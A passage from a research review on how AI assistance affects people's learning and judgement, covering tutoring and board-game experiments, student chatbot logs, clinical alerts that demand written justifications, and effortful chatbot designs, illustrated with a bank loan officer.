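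The feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of taking one full answer after another. People who got feedback were about as likely as those with AI alone to ask for at least one full answer (38% against 39%). But after taking one, they took the next in 56% of cases, compared with 70% without feedback. People who felt confident about fractions asked for fewer full answers in general, as did people who enjoy effortful thinking. The cognitive forcing designs tested on meal photographs helped this second group more than others, but the feedback showed no sign of doing so.

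People who could earn points for effort used the assistant on fewer problems, but they did not ask for significantly fewer full answers, and they solved no more of the test. The reward discouraged them from asking for help in general, rather than for full answers in particular. One participant, who also got feedback, asked the assistant for a nudge in the right direction "so i easily earn 5 points".

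People who got only the reward reported more mental effort than people who got only feedback, both during practice and in the test (p = 0.010 for both), but they did not learn more. Neither group's reported effort differed significantly from that of people with ordinary AI.

### Whether explaining beats other kinds of effort

So far, explaining has not done better than hints or feedback. Hints gave the only significant gain over an ordinary chatbot in the experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, and feedback improved test scores among people who explained nothing. Explaining beat prediction in the second programming study, but the clear advantage was in how well people judged their own ability. No experiment here compared explaining, hints and feedback under otherwise equal conditions with enough participants to tell their effects apart. Research on self-explanation in students gives some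 reason to expect a small advantage for explaining.

The designs that worked also all left users to do part of the problem. Someone taking hints has to find the next step, and someone who sees that the AI did all of her last fraction problem may do the next one herself. Effort that didn't involve the problem achieved nothing, whether users typed out the AI's code by hand or tried to earn points by going without help.

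For the bank, this favours asking the officer about the next step over asking her for reasons. Suppose the AI shows her that the bakery's income fell by a third and then asks what she would want to find out before deciding. She might well say "why it fell", and the AI could then show her the repair bill and the sales figures since. This gives her practice in deciding what to find out, which she would need to do on a day without the AI, whereas writing two sentences to explain a recommendation already on the screen mostly gives her practice in reading.

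### Whether people can tell what they have learned

Companies often ask users only how well they think they understand something, and a chatbot's clear answers could easily inflate that self-rating. In the experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at an average of 4.65 out of 5, but the researcher's grades for them averaged 1.90 out of 3. Users who had to explain their reasoning rated themselves at 4.32 and scored 2.36. On a common scale from 0 to 100, the ordinary chatbot's users rated themselves at 91 and scored 63, while those who had to explain rated themselves at 83 and scored 79.

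These scales measure different things, so the size of each gap means little, but the comparison between the groups is suggestive. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from higher grades and the rest from lower confidence. The difference in grades narrowly missed statistical significance, and the paper has no usable test of the difference in confidence. Its reported results for the understanding questionnaire are almost identical to those for the graded answers, which looks like a mix-up.

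Maier and colleagues found no such overconfidence. Before the test, people predicted how many of the six problems they would solve, and every group beat its prediction by an average of between half a problem and one problem. People were also fairly good at telling which of their answers were right. When comparing a right and a wrong answer from the same person, the person had been more confident in the right one around 70% to 76% of the time. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups, so the feedback seems to have changed what people did without making them better at judging their own performance.

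Differences between the tasks probably explain the disagreement. In the fractions experiment, people saw the correct solution after every practice problem, so they could roughly track how well they were doing. People reading a chatbot's explanation of an academic concept get no such correction, and the explanation feels clear whether or not they could repeat it, much as a zip seems simple until someone has to explain how it works.

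Shen and Tamkin's programmers also had some sense of how much they had learned. Those who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it, and they had in fact learned more. Some of those with AI said they had been lazy or still had gaps, and wished they had paid more attention to how the library worked. But they gave these answers after taking the quiz, which may have shown them the gaps.

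A loan officer is more like the person reading about a concept, because she rarely finds out soon whether a decision was right. Her confidence can therefore be much higher or lower than her ability warrants. The bank would learn more by testing her on a few old files without the AI, and then showing her what happened to the borrowers, than by asking how well she understands the work.

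## What conversation logs show about users who explain their thinking unasked

Some people explain their reasoning to a chatbot without being asked. A loan officer might type "I'd refuse this because income fell, but I can't see why it fell", while a colleague types only "Approve or refuse?" Researchers can use chat logs to compare how well these two kinds of user later work without AI. In two studies, those who explained their thinking did better, but they may have been more capable or more motivated to begin with.

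### Two board games

Li and colleagues had people play endgame puzzles online, first with an AI assistant and then alone. In the first study, 139 people played Connect Four, in which players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. On the one similar puzzle they played alone, they scored a point each time one of their three moves was the best available.

In the second study, 111 people played Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They had to send the assistant at least five messages. Their score was the average number of discs, out of 64, that they held at the end of two puzzles played alone. Another 100 people played all three puzzles without AI.

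The assistant ran on GPT-5.5, and the researchers gave it the best next move so that players would rarely get bad advice. They told it to coach players but let it give the answer to anyone who asked.

Three language models then labelled each message by its function, with disagreements settled by majority vote. A message could have several labels. "Thinking aloud" meant stating some reasoning or a plan, and about a third of messages in each game did so. A "solution request" was an open question such as "What should I do now?" The solution request label is much more reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, a human coder's agreement with the models was 0.94 for solution requests and 0.62 for thinking aloud. When the coder relabelled 65 messages, the coder's first and second labels for thinking aloud agreed at only 0.40.

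Li and colleagues found patterns in Connect Four and then tested them in Othello. In both games, people who thought aloud in a larger share of their messages later played better alone, with a rank correlation of +0.18 in Connect Four and +0.36 in Othello. In Othello, people who asked for the solution more often played worse (−0.22).

The evidence against asking for solutions is weaker. The −0.22 comes from Othello alone, and the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for thinking aloud. In Connect Four, the better players asked for moves too, but they included some reasoning in 8.6% of their requests, compared with 1.4% for the weaker players.

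While they still had the assistant, however, Othello players who asked for solutions finished the puzzle with more discs (+0.38), and thinking aloud made no detectable difference. A bank that judged its officers only by their work with the AI might therefore reward the ones who learn least from it.

### What the assistant gave in return

The assistant's replies also correlated with how well Othello players later did alone. Players did better if more of the replies described the position on the board (+0.23) and worse if more of them named the best move (−0.24). The data only partly support the idea that thinking aloud prompted those descriptions. The table shows how each kind of message changed the odds of each kind of reply.

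| Assistant's reply | Player thought aloud | Player asked for the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Named the best move | × 0.44 | × 12.95 |
| Asked the player a question | × 2.31 | × 0.16 |
| Gave a hint | × 1.85 | × 0.16 |
| Described the position | × 1.20 (could be chance) | × 0.26 |

Players who asked for moves mostly got them. Players who thought aloud got more questions and hints and fewer answers, but not significantly more descriptions of the board. Such descriptions were more common after questions about the rules or the position, and especially after questions about a move the player had already made.

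Players who write different messages may also face different positions, so Li and colleagues replayed real messages to the assistant with one thing changed. When they changed a question about a particular move into an open request for a move, the share of replies naming the best move rose from 46% to 94%. When they changed a question about the next move into one about the last move, the share describing the board rose from 16% to 94%, though they tried this on only 32 messages. Replies from three other AI models changed in the same direction. The way people phrase a message therefore changes the help they get. But the replays didn't add or remove reasoning, and nobody played on afterwards, so they provide no evidence about learning.

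Messages labelled as thinking aloud could still get very different help. One Othello player argued that White could not take a certain corner. The assistant traced the diagonal along which White could take it, and the player admitted they hadn't realised that diagonals counted. Later, the same player said they would play the move the assistant had recommended, and the assistant replied that it trusted that move. Only the first message contained a mistake for the assistant to correct.

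Li and colleagues found the same contrast when they sorted 139 of these messages by the replies they tended to get. Players who proposed a move and asked whether it was good often got the best move in reply, much as if they had asked for it. Players who asked why something had happened rarely did. The researchers found no sign that either type of message predicted later play, but most players wrote too few of them to test this fairly. At the bank, "I'm inclined to refuse, is that right?" would probably get a verdict, but "Why would a sound business lose a third of its income?" probably wouldn't.

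### Better players or better conversations

These patterns could arise even if thinking aloud doesn't help anyone. More able players may simply explain more, as may have been true of the physics students who explained more to themselves. Keen players may also both write more and study the board more carefully.

Li and colleagues tried to rule out differences in skill. Every player rated their own skill, then made a first move before the assistant was available and said how confident they were in it. None of these three measures was closely related to thinking aloud, and controlling for them barely changed the link between thinking aloud and later play in either game. But they are poor measures of ability, partly because the researchers had already excluded self-described skilled players and anyone who confidently made the right first move. Among the people who never had AI, they didn't predict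 scores on the later Othello puzzles. Message length doesn't explain the link, since longer messages predicted better play only to the extent that they contained more reasoning.

People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages later held 1.78 more discs per game than people who never had the assistant. Li and colleagues read this as a gain for those who reasoned most, rather than a loss for those who didn't. But as a whole, the people who had the assistant averaged only 0.25 discs more than the group without it, a difference that could be chance. The players who thought aloud less must then have averaged about the same as people without AI, or slightly worse. The results would look much the same if the assistant had taught nobody anything and the better players had simply thought aloud more.

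Motivation is harder to rule out than skill as an explanation for the link between thinking aloud and later doing well alone. Othello players who later did well alone had reported more effort while using the assistant (4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the rest). Most of the link remained after controlling for reported effort, but a single rating is a crude measure of how hard someone was trying.

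A little evidence suggests that people's style of asking is not fixed. *What the submission does not show* (2026) followed mathematics students through three tasks with a chatbot. Of the 15 who completed all three, only five kept the same main type of request. If the task can change how people talk to an AI, a well-designed prompt might also change it.

### Students and their chatbots

Logs from real courses cover more people over a longer time, but they offer limited support. McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2025), in *The StudyChat Dataset*, collected 16,851 messages that 203 students sent to a chatbot during a university course on AI. They labelled the messages and compared them with grades, including those from exams taken without AI. In one semester, students who asked more conceptual questions did better on the first exam.

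That result may well be a fluke. McNichols and colleagues tested 8 broad and 31 specific types of message against nine grades in each of two semesters, about 700 tests in all. Chance alone would produce around 35 significant results, and they found 20. One of these linked thanking the chatbot with a lower score on the final exam. Adding the counts of message types to students' earlier grades didn't significantly improve predictions of any exam score. Their scheme also labels messages by what students wanted and has no label for reasoning aloud.

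Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, looked at the chatbot's replies in the same conversations. More than 95% of the replies either explained an approach or solved the problem, and hints and questions were rare. The chatbot had been told only to be helpful, whereas Li and colleagues had told theirs to coach. Students who reasoned aloud to an ordinary chatbot may therefore have had little chance of getting a hint. Knowing how much help the replies gave also barely improved predictions of exam scores.

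Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, studied German 14- and 15-year-olds who, unlike participants in the board-game studies, took a proper maths test beforehand. Requests made up 82% of the pupils' messages. Only 6% of messages mentioned what pupils understood or were unsure about, which is the nearest thing in the study to thinking aloud. Pupils who planned, monitored or evaluated more in their messages did no better on a later test than their first test predicted. Those whose requests shifted during the session towards explanations and methods, and away from answers and checking, did better than predicted, but most pupils shifted the other way.

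### Reasons people offer and reasons they owe

Even if volunteered reasons do help, required ones may not. A player who explains a move unasked has a thought to share and chooses when to share it. Users who must give a reason every time will sometimes have none, and may write something empty, as the students did when they wrote "worth adding" beside bad suggestions. Someone who volunteers a reason to an assistant also expects an answer, whereas nobody may ever read the justification an officer is required to type.

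*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports on a university course on mathematical proof in which 153 students could use two AI tools. One was a chatbot that accepted any question. The other gave feedback only after students submitted their own written proof. Every 100 extra messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score about three points lower, even after the researchers controlled for results on the previous exam and students' confidence. Use of the feedback tool had no such association.

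Less confident students used both tools more, so low confidence alone doesn't explain the contrast. But the students chose which tool to use, and anyone with a proof to submit has already made some progress. A student who is completely stuck can only use the chatbot.

In one conversation from that course, a student explained their reasoning step by step and still got a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot, which ran on the older GPT-4o. The student described a way of counting the five-card hands with exactly two jacks and asked why it gave the wrong number. The method missed hands in which the other three cards included a pair or three of a kind, but the chatbot said it counted some hands more than once. Li and colleagues' players ran less risk of a wrong diagnosis because their assistant had access to the best move.

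Prompting users to explain has had some success in small experiments. *HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested an add-on that stops vague questions to a chatbot and has students specify what knowledge they need and what kind of help they want. Among 40 students learning web programming, those who used it remembered more a week later than those who were only trained in asking questions (d = 1.10). They also wrote more specific first drafts of their questions, before any prompting from the add-on, so they seem to have picked up the habit. But they were describing the help they wanted rather than their reasoning, often by picking from a list, and the chatbot probably gave them better help as a result.

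*Practice Less, Explain More* (2026) studies something closer to a requirement to give reasons. Calculus students who had to explain their reasoning in their own words, with feedback from an AI, completed about a quarter as many practice problems as a comparison group. They learned about as much overall and gave better explanations on new kinds of problems. This suggests that having to explain can make up for less practice, but it doesn't show that explaining produces better answers.

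### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of the studies reviewed in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* randomly assigned how hard people thought. Researchers can assign people an interface, but people then decide how hard to think. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It measured people's skill at logic puzzles before they had AI, then randomly made the AI's help cheap or costly to request. People asked for more help when it was cheap and seem to have improved less, though the evidence for that is weak. The same approach could work for studying what happens when users explain their thinking.

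Everyone would first play several Othello puzzles alone, to measure their skill, and then one with the assistant, to see who explains unasked. The researchers would then randomly divide them into four groups for further puzzles with the assistant:

- The first group would chat freely, as before.
- The second would have to write their reasoning with every message, and the assistant would see it.
- The third would have to do the same, but the assistant would see only their question.
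- The fourth would spend the same time retyping the assistant's last reply.

Everyone would finish with new puzzles alone, some that day and some a week later.

If thinking aloud is only a sign of a good player, the four groups should do equally well. If putting thoughts into words helps in itself, the second and third groups should both beat the fourth. If it helps mainly by getting better replies from the assistant, only the second group should beat the fourth. The free round would show whether the requirement helps people who never explain unasked, the people a designer wants to reach. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the 1.78-disc gap, the researchers would need about 180 people in each group, and considerably more to compare those who volunteer reasons with those who don't.

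A bank could run the same test with old loan files instead of puzzles. It would have to include files the AI gets wrong, because on those the AI's hints could make an officer more likely to wrongly refuse a loan.

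## What happens when working systems demand reasons

Doctors have had to give reasons to hospital software for years. For example, if a doctor orders a drug to which the patient may be allergic, a warning appears, and the doctor often has to pick or type a reason before going ahead. Most of these warnings follow fixed rules, such as flagging any two drugs that interact. Unlike an AI adviser, these rules don't take most of the patient's case into account, and doctors often know that.

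The hospital evidence is still useful because it can show whether busy professionals who must give reasons month after month write anything sensible, whether their decisions change and whether the change lasts. It is much less useful for judging whether they can tell good advice from bad, because the trials mostly count how often doctors followed a guideline, without checking whether it was right for each patient.

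### A reason that colleagues can read

Viruses cause most coughs and colds, and antibiotics don't work against viruses, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, suspected that many of these doctors already knew the guidelines, in which case more teaching would achieve little. They designed a prompt called "accountable justification", which works as follows:

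1. The doctor orders an antibiotic and enters a diagnosis that doesn't call for one, such as a cold or acute bronchitis.
2. An alert appears with a short summary of the guideline.
3. A doctor who still wants to prescribe ticks a box and types a reason. There are no ready-made reasons to choose from.
4. The reason goes into the patient's record, where colleagues can see it, and the alert warns the doctor of this.
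5. If the doctor types nothing, the record will read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".
6. If the doctor cancels the order, no reason is necessary and nothing goes into the record.

In the fifth step, a doctor can leave the box empty and still prescribe, but doing so is awkward because colleagues will see that she gave no reason. The software does not show the alert for patients with certain other illnesses, such as heart failure, because the guidelines may not fit them.

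A pilot at a single Chicago clinic found no benefit. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, randomly assigned 28 clinicians to different combinations of this prompt and two other measures. Unnecessary prescribing fell from 22.2% of visits to 4.7% among clinicians who got the prompt, and from 29.4% to 5.9% among those who didn't. The researchers suspect that prescribing fell in both groups because clinicians knew they were in a study, or because colleagues in the same clinic influenced one another. The clinicians wrote only 46 unnecessary prescriptions that year, too few to reveal even a fairly large effect. The estimated odds ratio was 0.98, with a confidence interval of 0.42 to 2.29.

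The main trial, published by Meeker, Linder and colleagues in JAMA in 2016, avoided some of these problems by randomising whole practices (47 in Boston and Los Angeles). Over 18 months, unnecessary prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with the prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. The prompt's effect is the difference between the two falls, which the researchers estimated at 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). A before-and-after comparison without control practices would have attributed the full 18-point fall to the prompt.

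In the year after the researchers switched the prompt off, unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group, according to *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, CIDRAP's news report on the follow-up. The two groups no longer differed significantly, so eighteen months of having to explain themselves had apparently not given most doctors a lasting habit.

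The same trial also tested regular emails comparing clinicians' prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. Some practices got only the emails, and others also got the prompt or another measure. After the emails stopped, the rate in these practices rose too, from 4.8% to 6.3%, but it stayed significantly below the control group's, even after adjustment for the other measures. The researchers suggested that doctors quickly notice when a prompt disappears, while the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves.

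### The same prompt for other decisions

Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, used a similar prompt in a trial with 371 clinicians at 60 practices. The prompt appeared when a clinician ordered a PSA blood test for prostate cancer for a man aged 76 or over, or a urine test without a specific reason for an older woman. It described the harms of unnecessary testing, and the clinician's reason appeared in the patient's chart under the heading "Testing Justification".

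After 18 months, clinicians with the prompt ordered 8.7 fewer PSA tests per 100 men a year than they would have if their testing had followed the control group's trend. Most of that gap arose because testing rose in the control group but barely changed among clinicians with the prompt. Unspecified urine testing fell by 5.5 per 100 women relative to the control group. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers counted a urine test as unnecessary if the records gave no specific reason for it. Clinicians who ordered just as many tests but recorded symptoms more carefully would have produced the same fall.

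The same trial included an alert about overtreating diabetes, which didn't ask for a reason, and its effect was only 1.4 per 100 patients. The alert might have done little even with a text box, because stopping a drug that a patient already takes is a bigger step than not ordering a test, so we can't conclude that the written reason made the difference. The diabetes alert also left slightly more of the overtreated patients with poorly controlled diabetes.

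HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that when the researchers removed these alerts, PSA testing went back up, but the reduction in urine testing lasted for at least a year. So a prompt's effect can continue after the prompt is removed. If some of the urine result came from better record-keeping, it may have lasted because that habit is easier to keep.

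All these trials compared no alert with a package that included a reminder of the guideline. An opioid trial in 48 practices comes closer to testing the effect of demanding a reason. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, gave every clinician an alert with the guideline when they prescribed an opioid to someone with new pain and no recent opioid use. In half the practices, clinicians also had to justify the prescription in free text. Patients received an opioid at 2.9% of visits in those practices and at 3.4% in the others. After adjustment for differences between practices, the gap could easily have been due to chance.

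The trial had two handicaps. Opioid prescribing was already far below the 15% to 20% seen in earlier data, which left little room for improvement. The groups that oversee the hospitals' records software had also asked the researchers not to insert a default sentence when a clinician left the box empty, so clinicians faced no penalty for giving no reason.

Across all the groups, clinicians went ahead with 88% of the prescriptions that had triggered an alert. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that the clinicians had made up their minds before placing the order. That would fit research on accountability, which finds that people who learn late that they must explain themselves mostly defend what they already think. But the 88% leaves out any clinician who remembered the alert and decided against prescribing before placing an order.

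*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) describes a trial that also required doctors to give written reasons. In it, 32 doctors received a list of patients eligible for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and had to choose whether to prescribe them for each patient and justify the choice. Prescribing rose by 4.1 percentage points compared with usual care, which was not statistically significant. Among doctors who also saw how they compared with their peers, it rose by 5.8 points, which was significant. The two results are too close to show that the peer comparison helped.

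| Decision that triggered the request | Note in the record if left blank | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, pilot | Yes | Odds × 0.98 (0.42 to 2.29) |
| Antibiotic, main trial | Yes | −7.0 points (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| PSA test | Yes | −8.7 per 100 (−10.2 to −7.1) |
| Urine test | Yes | −5.5 per 100 (−7.0 to −3.6) |
| Opioid | No | Odds × 0.74 (0.46 to 1.18) |

All three clear successes used the note about a missing reason. The note may have helped, but the trials differed in too many other ways to show that it caused the success.

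### Reasons typed to make an alert go away

Outside trials, demands for reasons can become almost meaningless. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) examined 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals over two and a half years. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. When overriding an alert, they were supposed to choose a reason from a menu and could then type an explanation.

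Doctors chose the menu option "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 37.7% of the overrides. Another 43.4% were marked "Physician Approved Override", which means only that the doctor had overridden the alert. So about four-fifths of the records contained no reason. Doctors typed something in only 13,461 cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". These entries are workarounds, with even less content than the stock phrases the students used to justify accepting bad suggestions.

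Most of these doctors' decisions were sound. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. Their sample overrepresented rare types of alert. Weighting their verdicts by how often doctors overrode each type would raise the figure to about 87%, though this estimate rests on small samples.

Many of the alerts had been pointless. Four-fifths of them warned about duplicate drugs, and a doctor could set off several by combining tablets of different strengths to make a single dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. On the wards, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered.

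Doctors may treat important alerts the same way. The pharmacists checked 74 overridden allergy alerts and judged that 35 should not have been overridden. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* describes this as alert fatigue, in which people who get too many warnings start to overlook most of them. The problem is long-standing and occurs in more than one country. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* cites studies from the past two decades in which doctors overrode between 58% and 96% of alerts, and reports a rate of 92% in the hospital it studied.

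Much the same could happen at a bank. If the AI's recommendations are nearly always sound and the loan officer has to justify each one, she will soon find a phrase that gets accepted and reuse it. A manager would then see that phrase both on files the officer had read carefully and on files she hadn't, such as the baker's.

### Questions that doctors answer properly

Doctors fill in some compulsory fields accurately. An academic medical centre in Chicago required them to state what each outpatient antibiotic prescription was for, usually by ticking a box for a type of infection. Papanikolla, Bursua and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the accuracy of a mandatory indication field*, compared 350 of these entries with the doctors' notes and found that 92.5% matched. Half of the 16 plainly wrong entries confused urinary and genital infections, so the hospital reworded the options. Earlier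 studies of similar fields, mostly in hospital wards, found accuracy between about 74% and 97%.

This question is easier than "Why?", because the doctor already knows the answer and can give it in a click. It also requires less justification, since a matching entry shows that the doctor recorded the diagnosis consistently but not that the patient needed an antibiotic. At the bank, the equivalent would be a required field for the cause of a fall in income. The officer would have to find the burst pipe to fill it in correctly, although she could still pick "unknown".

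The timing of a request for reasons matters as well as its wording. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It proposed a specific drug order and blocked the screen until the doctor accepted it, postponed it or chose a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it 14.6% of the time.

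The alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's record, often before the two had spoken. One doctor wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early", and another demanded, in capitals, the removal of an alert that kept them from starting a visit. Doctors could postpone the alert without giving a reason, and Samal and colleagues acknowledge that some may have used this as a workaround. In 18 cases, doctors postponed the alert again at a later visit.

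Still, many of the typed comments were informative. Doctors mentioned that the patient had had a dangerous reaction to the drug, that a kidney specialist was in charge, or that the patient didn't have kidney disease at all. Designers can use comments like these to find where a rule goes wrong, even if writing them doesn't improve the doctor's judgement. If someone reads them, users' reasons for rejecting an AI system's advice could help its developers in the same way.

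The high override rate also made the alert look less effective than it was. Blood pressure fell more in patients whose doctors saw the alert, and 49.9% of these patients received a recommended treatment, compared with 34.6% under usual care. Some doctors apparently dismissed the alert and later ordered the treatment themselves. Click records don't capture this influence, and they can also make an accidental order look like agreement. Doctors seem to have ordered a drug by mistake for at least four patients while responding to the alert.

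### Reasons only for disagreeing

In the antibiotic trials, doctors had to write a reason only when they departed from the guideline. Persell and colleagues deliberately designed the prompt this way, which made following the guideline the default. People tend to stick with a default because it takes less effort, because it looks like a recommendation, and because they expect to regret a bad outcome more if they actively chose it.

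Asking for reasons only when people reject a recommendation can change their decisions even if they don't think any harder. This does little harm when the recommendation is nearly always right, as with advice not to give antibiotics for a cold. But an AI's recommendation may be wrong much more often, and the demand pushes people towards it whether or not it is right.

The officer who read closely in the earlier example rejected 18 of the AI's 20 flawed recommendations and 16 of its 80 sound ones. If the bank then required a reason for every rejection, and she gave up half of each kind to save time, her overreliance would rise from 10% to 55%, because she would accept 11 flawed recommendations instead of 2. But her correct decisions would fall only from 82 to 81, because she would also stop rejecting eight sound recommendations. A bank that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly notice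 the change. In practice, she might drop her weakest objections first, which would make the loss smaller, though an objection that is hard to put into words isn't always weak.

Judges faced this kind of demand before most AI users did. A 2011 Kentucky law required them to consider a statistical risk score when setting bail. Release without a cash payment became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and judges who departed from it had to give a reason. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who studied more than a million cases, reported in 2018 that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. Those changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

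The economist Alex Albright found in 2019 that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with moderate scores. Having to give a reason evidently did not stop judges from using their discretion unevenly. The law introduced the default and the duty to give reasons at the same time as it gave the score a bigger role, so neither study can isolate the effect of the reasons. But Kentucky's experience suggests that a one-sided demand does not always put much pressure on people, because if any short reason is enough, an experienced professional can give one and carry on as before.

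Some legal duties to give reasons depend on the outcome rather than on whether the person agreed with a machine. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders that refuse credit to give specific reasons, or at least to tell applicants that they can ask for them. This duty is also one-sided, but in the baker's case it works against the AI's advice, because refusing him takes more explaining than lending to him. The lender could still meet the requirement without checking the file, by repeating the specific reason the AI gave, "income down by a third."

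The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so that the staff overseeing them can disregard or override the output. Those staff should also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. But the Act's rules on human oversight don't generally require staff to write down why they agreed or disagreed. A bank that wants such a record has to decide whether to ask officers for their reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing, as Tao and colleagues did with their students, or only for disagreeing.

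### How often, who reads them, and whether the alert is worth answering

The most obvious difference between the antibiotic prompt and the Saudi alerts is how often they appeared. In the year of the Chicago pilot, fewer than 8% of visits were for respiratory infections, and doctors saw the prompt only when they tried to prescribe an antibiotic at one of those visits. On the Saudi wards, alerts outnumbered drug orders by more than three to one. But rarity alone isn't enough to make a required reason work, since the opioid alert was even rarer and adding a required reason to it had no clear effect.

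It may matter more that someone else can read the explanation. The doctors in the successful trials knew that colleagues could see what they had written, or that they had written nothing. Feedback on a doctor's overall record creates similar pressure without requiring the doctor to type anything. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials on antibiotics for children, found that measures involving accountability and performance feedback had more consistent effects than stand-alone digital tools. But the evidence for feedback is imperfect. In the opioid trial, practices assigned to receive comparison emails were prescribing less even before the first email went out. The clinicians may have been anticipating the emails, or the practices may have differed from the start.

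The alert also has to be worth answering. The antibiotic prompt concerned a common, well-understood mistake, and the software suppressed it for patients who might be exceptions. Most Saudi alerts concerned nothing that needed fixing, so doctors learned to dismiss them. This suggests that systems giving AI advice shouldn't ask for a reason on every file. The bank could ask only when a loan is large, when the AI is unsure, or when the file contains something the recommendation doesn't mention.

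A trial now under way uses machine learning to decide when to ask doctors for their reasons. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates each eligible patient's risk of an opioid overdose every week. In one group of practices, doctors see a flag on high-risk patients. In another, they see the flag and must also respond to a request for a reason if they start a new opioid, prescribe a high dose or combine opioids with benzodiazepines, a type of sedative. They can dismiss the request or put it off, but it returns at the next visit where it applies. After they give a reason, it does not reappear for three months.

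This is much closer to AI advice than a fixed rule about colds is. Comparing the two groups should show whether prompts add anything to a prediction, but it won't isolate the effect of the written reasons, because the second group also gets a prompt to prescribe naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. Gellad and colleagues expect results by mid-2027.

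## How users experience the effort

Someone who finds a chatbot tiresome can switch to another in seconds, while a hospital doctor who is tired of alerts can't change software. Designers who add effort to a chatbot therefore need to know how it feels to use, as well as whether it works. Having to write doesn't always annoy users. In a comparison of six awkward chatbots, both the most and the least frustrating required users to write.

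### Six awkward chatbots

Chen and Gero had 24 people write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income. Participants wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six chatbots that made them work in different ways. The order varied between participants, so practice and tiredness should have affected all the designs about equally.

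Two of the chatbots demanded a contribution from the user, two restricted access to the answer, and two changed the answer itself:

- Think Multiplier accepted only prompts of at least 20 words, and its reply was at most about half as long as the prompt.
- User Echo had users draft a tentative answer of their own, then commented on the draft and added to it.
- Hold Reveal blurred its answer unless the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, which takes both hands.
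- Timer Lockout showed its answer for 15 seconds whenever the user moved a slider, and didn't allow copying.
- Less is More answered in a single sentence.
- Elenchus replied only with questions, in the manner of Socrates.

Chen and Gero rejected ideas such as shaking the text or replacing nouns with symbols because these changes made the answers too hard to read.

After each paragraph, participants rated their workload on five of the six NASA-TLX scales (all but time pressure) and their sense of ownership, meaning how strongly they felt the writing was their own. After an interview and 50 simple sums to clear their short-term memory, they wrote down whatever they remembered of each paragraph, and two researchers scored their recall from 0 to 1.

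With the ordinary chatbot, people took an average of 3.15 minutes per paragraph, rated their ownership at 2.00 out of 5 and scored 0.38 on recall. The table shows how much higher the averages were under the other conditions. The workload ratings appear to be on a scale of about 20 points.

| | Workload | Mental demand | Frustration | Minutes | Ownership | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | 5.7 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.92 | 0.23 |
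| User Echo | 2.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 2.0–2.3 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| Hold Reveal | 4.6 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.0–2.3 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Timer Lockout | 5.7 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 2.0–2.3 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| Less is More | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 2.0–2.3 | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Elenchus | 5.6 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 0.40 |
| No AI | 3.4 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.71 | 0.50 |

All six designs significantly increased workload, time and ownership, and all except User Echo significantly improved recall. In a separate test, participants tried to pick out a sentence they had written from among three fakes, one of which was a paraphrase. About 15 of the 24 succeeded for the paragraph they had written with the ordinary chatbot, compared with all 24 for Less is More and 23 for Elenchus. Chen and Gero think these two designs did best because neither supplied a finished paragraph, so users had to put one together themselves.

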